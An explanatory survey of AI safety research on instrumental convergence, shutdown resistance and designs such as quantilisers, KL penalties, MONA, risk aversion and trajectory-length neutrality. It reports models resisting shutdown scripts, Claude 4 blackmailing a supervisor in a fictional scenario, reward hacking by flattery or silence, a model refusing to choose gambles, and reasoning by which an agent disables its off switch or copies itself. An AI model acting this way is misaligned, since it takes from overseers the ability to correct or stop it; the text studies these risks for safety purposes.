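The result also depends on the assumption that utilities are independent. If the three states that require staying on were so alike that the agent always gave them the same utility, only half of the utility functions would favour staying on. Real agents probably value similar outcomes similarly, so a large number of possible futures is weaker evidence that an agent would favour staying on than it first appears. An agent with many quite different futures still has more to lose from shutdown, though.

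### Goals learned in training

The most important objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. Gallow mentions that an agent trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets the point aside to see what follows without it.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, discussed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), brings training into the argument by counting only the goals that fit it. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in the states it visits during training, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and others keep many options open, staying on earns more reward under most of those functions. Thorstad objects that treating the functions as equally likely makes training irrelevant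 outside the exact cases it covers. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have no better than even odds of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Trained models generalise much better than this, so we can't infer the probability of a goal from a count of reward functions.

An expected utility maximiser can also care about its own actions, not only about the state of the world. Suppose the assistant's utility for the month is its total score if it leaves the switch alone, and zero if it tampers with the switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 5,700 points, so the assistant prefers to do that. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so money pumps give the agent no reason to change them. A utility function can also cover only a narrow domain. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they consider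 only legal moves, so they never consider tricking their opponents or seizing more computers.

These restrictions need careful wording. A fixed penalty of 500 points for tampering would deter the assistant, which could gain only 300, but not one that expects ten times as many conversations and could gain 3,000. Even the stricter rule does not cover persuading the operator to remove the switch.

A common reply is that training for long and useful tasks works against such restrictions. An agent that cares only about a narrow domain can't run a business. Developers can easily check whether a trading agent made money, but may need months to find out whether each trade was legal, so training on results rewards any method that works, including removing obstacles. A long project also requires an agent to find tools, recover from setbacks and plan for interruptions, which are much the same skills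 that seeking power requires.

But developers also have commercial reasons to restrict agents, because customers don't want an agent that damages their systems or breaks the law. Developers could train a second model to copy a successful agent except where it breaks a rule. This might require about twice as much training, which is expensive but possible. The method would be less useful if the first agent were already dangerous, or if people couldn't tell when it was breaking the rules.

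The dispute is therefore mainly about what training produces. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the instrumental convergence thesis as depending on an agent's capabilities and goals. It notes that the criticisms change what the thesis's supporters need to show but don't remove the safety concern, which seems right.

### The shutdown button

An agent can have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if it faces only a few possible futures. Elliott Thornley studied agents that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it themselves. If such an agent cares only about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, it will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two. Suppose staying on is worth 6, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance that someone presses the button is 10% if the agent leaves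 it alone and 2% if the agent interferes. Leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and interfering has an expected value of 0.98 × 6 = 5.88, so the agent interferes. If shutdown were worth more than staying on, the agent would press the button itself. This is why some researchers try to train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice in the same way. If the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, ignoring the request makes the outcome worse. The request is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose it convinces the agent that staying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with utility −100. Staying on then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−100) = −4.6, so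 the agent prefers to shut down.

This works only if the disaster counts in the agent's utility function and the agent trusts the person who made the request. An assistant that maximises recorded scores has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves the scores unchanged. Thorstad replies that it is a long way from an agent that doesn't always do what people want to one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair criticism of the theorem as a proof of catastrophic risk, but it is less reassuring about a wrapper whose designer has written down a simple utility function, because that function need not refer to human wishes.

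### Applying the argument to language-model agents

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that whether such arguments succeed may depend on how a system is built. Several parts of the design matter for the agents described earlier.

How much an agent can gain by avoiding shutdown depends on how far ahead it plans. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, survival helps the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee. Christopher King's search agent plans to the end of one conversation. If the chance of shutdown during that conversation is one in a thousand and the score would otherwise be 6, disabling the switch raises the expected score by 0.006, which even a small drawback would outweigh. An agent whose goal covers a company's profits over ten years has much more to gain.

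The agent must also be able to consider actions that gain power or prevent shutdown. DeLLMa and the controller by Vatsa and Eiers choose from lists of actions, so neither can disable an off switch unless someone lists that action. A search over free text isn't limited in this way, although the language model may rarely propose interfering with the switch.

Access to tools matters here, as it did for reward tampering. An agent that can run code with the necessary permissions might change the shutdown script or copy itself to another computer.

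Finally, the agent's predictor must forecast the shutdown and its effect on utility. A wrapper that predicts only how a customer will respond to the next message may never simulate an operator shutting it down. Hiding the switch is weak protection, however, because language models are trained on a lot of text about how people shut down computers. A capable model may infer that a switch exists, and the agent may then prepare for it.

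These points concern a wrapper with one utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that language models themselves sample plausible continuations of a conversation, so they don't fit the argument's assumption of an agent with one overriding goal. This is a good objection to treating an ordinary chatbot as a maximiser, but it doesn't apply to a program that collects many of a model's answers and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

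### Goals written in readable text

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built around language models make a catastrophe much less likely. They meant agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly ask a language model what to do next. In one experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. One agent began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the others for their votes. Anyone could read its goal and plans in its memory.

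Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see three advantages in this design. The first is that people can state the goal in words instead of a reward formula. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the robot learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent told to stack the bricks would understand what the researchers meant.

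A language agent is also less likely to confuse a means with an end. One agent, trained to open chests where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys even where they were plentiful. A language agent would know that spare keys are useless. People, or a less capable AI system, could also read a language agent's plans and stop it if it planned to seize power.

They apply this to an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four steps towards catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).

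| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding power-seeking is much harder than building similar systems that may seek power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

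The reductions are illustrations rather than measurements. The table mostly shows that moderate changes to several steps can greatly change the product.

The language model inside the agent might have goals of its own, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is unlikely to matter. They point out that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and that its parameters don't change while the agent runs. To pursue a secret plan, it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

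A commenter replied that developers would train language models specifically to act as agents. Such a model could learn that its answers have consequences, and could learn goals that don't match the written ones. The commenter also doubted that the memory would always be in readable language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that these would be different systems, and that they had claimed only that some ways of building language agents are safer. The commenter then questioned whether people would build only the safer kind, as the low estimates of risk partly assume.

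Events have mostly supported the commenter. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, and agents like those that attacked Hugging Face know that their text runs commands. Readable plans still help people catch misbehaviour, but a written goal doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it, and it doesn't remove instrumental reasons to seek power or resist shutdown. An agent told only to organise a party can still work out that it must stay switched on until the party, though it may also understand that the host wouldn't want it to resist shutdown.

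A related argument is that language models learn to imitate people, so human psychology helps predict and guide them. People are often selfish, but friendship, wages and law enforcement usually get them to cooperate. The same incentives might work on AI systems of roughly human ability, but they would fail with a system far more capable than anyone enforcing the rules, much as dictators often abuse unchecked power. On this view, such a system would have to value its own survival only as a way to help others. Few people are that selfless, so developers would need to add many fictional examples of people who are to the training text.

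One reply is to add more safeguards to the wrapper. For example, a second model could check each step of the agent's reasoning against its written goal and delete any step that departs from it. The first side answers that a system cleverer than its checker would look for ways around the checks unless it already had the right goals. Developers could both add a checker and try to give the system the right goals, but neither argument establishes how much of a model's human character survives heavy training on rewards.

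### Shutdown tests

Imitation may also lead models to resist shutdown, because the people and fictional machines in their training text usually try to survive. Researchers who test for this behaviour therefore have to distinguish between several possible causes.

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test so far, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that the next time it ran the command, a script would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the test, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

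How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. A request to comply with shutdown reduced the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told explicitly to shut down even if this interrupted its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

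The simplest explanation is that the models were following their original instructions to solve problems, which shutdown would have interrupted. This partly fits the instrumental argument, in which the coffee robot also stays on to finish its task. But this explanation also implies that a clear instruction can remove the resistance, as it did for GPT-5 and almost did for o3.

Training may also have taught the models to persist. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks rewards models that get past obstacles, and a shutdown script may look like another obstacle. This would fit Grok 4's behaviour, but so would a general weakness at following instructions. Researchers could test whether resistance comes from habit or maximisation by varying the number of problems left. A maximiser should resist more with many problems left than with one, while resistance from habit might stay the same.

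DeepMind's interpretability team found evidence against a desire to survive in three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the team clarified the strongest shutdown instruction, telling them to shut themselves down by continuing to run the command. They also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, unless it was hiding its preference.

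In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This behaviour would be dangerous in a real company whatever the reason for it. Claude may have been trying to protect its work or its existence, or it may have been playing a role, since a secret affair and a deadline are familiar elements of a thriller. If it was role-playing, blackmail should become less common when the same threat of shutdown comes with duller details.

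Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, in which continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for models with clear instructions. But people who rely on an off switch need it to work almost every time, so a model that resists even 2% of shutdown attempts is a problem.

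## Designs that limit maximisation

An agent that maximises a utility function may exploit errors in its score or benefit from avoiding shutdown. Several designs try to keep some of the benefits of maximisation while limiting how far the agent takes it. Some restrict which actions the agent can choose, others change what it values, and the most cautious proposal leaves out the goal.

### Quantilisers

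*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the quantiliser, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The motivating example is a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, a goal that gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantiliser instead starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

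Suppose the base model in the running example is the trusted distribution and q = 0.1. The top tenth of its replies consists of C, with probability 0.05, and B, with the remaining 0.05, so the quantiliser sends each half the time. If C is flattery worth only 1, the average true worth is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

| q | A | B | C | Average predicted score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
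| 1 (base model) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.90 | 5.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 6.50 | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.05 (maximiser) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

A mild quantiliser slightly improves on the base model, but a strict one still does badly, because flattery makes up a large share of the highest-scoring replies.

The design does guarantee a limit on harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, π(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

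expected harm = Σ π(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million actions drawn from the trusted distribution does $1 million of damage, the average damage per action is $1 under that distribution and at most $10 under a quantiliser with q = 0.1. A maximiser would do $1 million of damage every time if the damaging action had the highest score.

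The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. No agent that satisfies it for every possible kind of harm can get a higher expected score than the quantiliser. An agent that chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. The quantiliser gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

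Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because the chance that a reply turns up in n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. Best-of-four therefore does at most four times the expected harm of the base model, the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.25. The quantiliser has the higher average predicted score, 6.6 compared with 6.32.

The bound weakens over long tasks if the agent quantilises each step separately. With q = 0.1 and ten messages, a harmful conversation can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilising whole conversations keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then can't do much better than the people or model it draws from. If they produce a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, the agent will produce it at most once in 100,000.

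The main objection is that we may not have a distribution to trust. A base model has learned from fraud and thrillers as well as helpful conversations, and ten times a small chance of serious harm may be too much. An agent can also come into conflict with people without pushing its goal to an extreme. The bound protects against plans for such conflict only if they are very rare in the trusted distribution.

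### KL penalties and imitation

A KL penalty also keeps an agent close to a trusted policy, but it limits the average log ratio between the two policies, whereas a quantiliser caps the ratio for each action. In the earlier example of the mistaken score of one million, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats gave a one-in-a-million reply a thousand times as often as the trusted policy. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could give that reply at most ten times as often.

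Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a further problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. In practice, developers don't have the trusted policy, only a model that predicts it. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the training data don't rule it out. An agent that always takes this action has a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the people. Training the model to predict people well doesn't prevent this, because giving the action a small probability barely reduces the model's accuracy.

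The central theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, which favours short programs. The proof takes any program that could have produced the people's actions so far and alters it to behave as before until some event first happens, then follow a policy that gets nearly the highest possible utility. The two programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before the event can favour one over the other. The predictor gives the altered program less weight only because it is longer.

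Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits. The altered program then has about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent that switches to its policy adds about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of divergence. It adds this only once, however long it runs afterwards. If developers allow 0.1 nats per message, the total allowance reaches 14 nats after 140 messages. The extra instruction is short when the utility function and the event are both simple to describe, and a sum of rewards is a very simple utility function.

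More training data helps little. The simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes harder to describe as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over each 256-token conversation, the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

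The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many such replies. They used much of their allowance at the start, after which staying silent used almost none because the base model predicted more silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total allowance had at least as large a share of empty replies.

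An allowance of 10 nats can make something 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. This supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple patterns that its predictor hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test the prediction about capable agents in new situations. The agents' behaviour was also rude rather than catastrophic, and the theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

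The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. Suppose one model gives replies A, B and D probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. An agent with a finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can never send D, because the imitator gives D zero probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the agent's KL divergence from the trusted people is no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

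This requires people to be available, though the agent should need them less and less as it learns. It also limits how far the agent can go beyond human behaviour. The largest obstacle is that nobody has a practical way to build the imitator. One could approximate it roughly by training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

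### Short horizons

An agent can also do less harm if it doesn't plan far ahead. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) points out that an agent powerful enough to take over the world could give itself maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime. If training scores each action only on the reward at that step, this reason to take over disappears.

Such an agent would also ignore useful preparation. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adds an overseer's judgement to the score for each step:

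score for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent therefore gets its foresight from the overseer and doesn't discover long plans by trying them and seeing which ones work.

For the three messages about the faulty laptop, suppose the overseer thinks asking what the screen shows is worth 3 extra points.

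| Message | Immediate score | Approval from a careful overseer | Total | Approval from a fooled overseer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a repair | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask what the screen shows | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claim that nobody could repair it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If the overseer is careful, the agent asks the question instead of making the false claim, even though the claim would lead to the highest score at the end of the conversation. The agent makes the claim if the overseer believes it and thinks it sets useful expectations.

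The method therefore removes the incentive for reward hacking that takes several steps, such as gaining access to a database now to change a rating later. It doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw within a single step. *MONA* presents this as a good tradeoff because single-step hacking is easier to deal with. That is plausible when steps are small enough for a person to understand, but less so when one step is a long program.

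The overseer must also give approval before seeing the results. Otherwise, if a trick raised later scores, the overseer could approve the steps that set it up, and training would reinforce long plans again. The main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if its early steps look pointless to the overseer. Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model, since a language model has already learned from people who make long plans.

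### Risk aversion

An agent may take a small chance of enormous power because its utility function makes the prize so valuable. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to value additional resources less and less, whatever their final goals. The recommended utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where a larger α means stronger risk aversion. With α = 1, a sure 2 has utility 1 − exp(−2) = 0.86. A 10% chance of 1,000 has utility 0.10, because no amount of wealth has a utility above 1. The agent takes the sure 2, while a risk-neutral agent values the gamble at 100 and takes that.

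This agent still maximises expected utility and satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so money pumps give it no reason to change. It also doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. Adding existing wealth w to every prize multiplies each exp(−αx) by the same number, exp(−αw), which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

Risk aversion offers a way to buy the cooperation of an AI with bad goals. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. With α = 0.01 per dollar, it cooperates if

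0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)] > 0.50

which holds when x is at least $394. Forethought calculates that this equals a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. With the same probabilities, a risk-neutral AI would want 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, of whatever a successful rebellion would bring it.

Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal, if the theft is small and almost certain to succeed. Suppose the AI could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09, while cooperating for $394 has 0.50, so the AI cooperates. With α = 1, stealing has 0.99 and cooperating has 0.51, so the AI steals. However, a wide range of α values is acceptable. An AI with α = 0.000001 would need $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

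The arrangement fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, because then no sum is large enough. It gives no protection against a system that is nearly certain of winning. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter worried that the arrangement would remove warning shots, since an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. One of the authors replied that people could pay earlier systems to reveal their bad goals, which would serve as a warning without the damage. That reply seems right only if those systems trust the offer.

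Strong risk aversion may also conflict with good goals. A strongly risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without limits, and considers it better suited to systems that follow instructions within rules.

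When a reader suggested quantilisers, one of the authors called them similar in spirit but said that training one is an open problem. A wrapper can approximate a quantiliser by drawing many replies and picking one of the best at random, but that doesn't make the underlying model behave like one.

### Training models to be risk-averse

Developers can train a model on gambles for small sums, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, which stood for cooperating with people, about 2% of the time.

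| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | About 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering changes the network's internal activity while it runs, without training it. The improvement is large, given that the prizes grew by up to 98 orders of magnitude. But the best models still took the risky option about a third of the time, which Zhang and colleagues say isn't reliable enough for a failsafe.

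In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of the kind of agent they wanted, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put them in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. They then trained the model to match that copy's probabilities without seeing the description itself. The training used open-ended situations, not the menus of numerical gambles used in the main test.

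The results depended on the model family. On the main test, two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted copies, while two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by having the model act through a tool, the best-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, training on gambles worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in one test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

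Statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules for particular situations. The training also made all four models favour immediate rewards more. This unintended change might make long-term schemes less attractive, but it also shows that training for one attitude can change others.

Without such training, leading models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of game tokens and a gamble with an even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing. The gamble's expected value was 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57 on average and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral. They think newer models are more consistent because these models more often calculate the expected values and choose the higher one. GPT-5.6 Sol did this almost regardless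 of the prize, and even when a scenario involved legal constraints.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. More capable models therefore don't have to be risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about gambles may not predict how it acts as an agent, which fits the earlier evidence that preferences carry over poorly between tasks.

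### Neutrality about trajectory length

Risk aversion makes rebellion unattractive to an agent, but it doesn't make the agent neutral about being switched off. To address this, Thornley has also proposed a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

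A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much better either becomes. This is a kind of incomplete preference, so the agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, as described earlier. Indifference would be too fragile, because any small improvement to a long run would make the agent prefer to stay on.

Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply neutrality about length, meaning that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as if it were certain it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment.

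Suppose the assistant's operator may switch it off halfway through the month. The assistant's total score is 3,000 if that happens and 6,000 otherwise. Interfering with the switch would lower the chance of shutdown from 10% to 1%, but would also lower its score by one point whether or not it was shut down.

| | Chance of short run | Score, short run | Score, long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
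| Leave the switch alone | 10% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| Interfere | 1% | 2,999 | 5,999 | 5,969 |

An ordinary maximiser interferes, because 5,969 is more than 5,700. A neutral agent gives the short run some fixed weight k and the long run 1 − k, whichever action it takes. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

k × 3,000 + (1 − k) × 6,000

and interfering is worth exactly one point less for every k. So the agent leaves the switch alone. This reasoning requires both lengths to remain possible whichever action the agent takes. If interfering made a short run impossible, the agent would have no preference between the two actions and might choose either at random.

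The protection depends on interference with the switch leaving the assistant worse off. If interfering also removed slow monitoring software and earned the assistant a point at every run length, a neutral assistant would do it. If accidents that end its run count as shutdown, the assistant also has no reason to prevent them, so its owners would have to protect it.

To train this behaviour, Thornley proposes giving an agent less reward when it repeats a length it has recently chosen, without letting it remember which lengths it chose. Suppose the agent plays twice, earning 1 the first time, then 1 if it chooses a different length and 0.5 if it chooses the same one. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5, but tossing a coin each time earns 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 on average. Since the agent can't deliberately alternate, a coin toss is the best it can do. In this framework, having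 no preference between two lengths means choosing between them at random.

In experiments published in 2025, Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well for simple reinforcement learning agents. This shows that training can produce the behaviour, but not that a capable language model would keep it when a real operator tried to shut it down. Thorstad counts this work among the technical solutions to the shutdown problem, which he argues impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without these solutions, and he thinks the evidence does not settle how likely that is.

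### Predictors without goals

The designs above all leave the agent with a goal. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would have none. It would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities that account for its uncertainty about those theories. For example, it might estimate how likely a drug is to cause liver damage, but it wouldn't try to get the drug approved.

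The drawback of a predictor is that it can't do tasks such as running a support desk or repairing a program by itself, so someone else has to decide what to do and carry it out. This takes time, and companies that want to replace human labour will be tempted to use agents instead. One proposed compromise is to have the predictor check an agent's actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

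A user could easily add the missing maximiser. The wrapper described at the start needs only a predictor, a utility function and a loop that compares actions. If Scientist AI answers questions about the consequences of actions, a short program can query it about a million actions and carry out the one with the highest expected utility. A more accurate predictor would make this agent more capable. Building the predictor without a goal therefore doesn't protect anyone from a user who supplies one, so its operators would have to control who can use it and which questions it answers.

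Using the predictor to check another agent has a related weakness. Suppose the predictor misses one in every 10,000 harmful actions. If the agent considers a million actions, 10,000 of them harmful, about one harmful action will pass the check. A maximiser will choose that action if it has the highest score, whereas a quantiliser usually won't unless the action is common in the trusted distribution. It therefore makes sense to combine a checker with a limit on how hard the agent searches.
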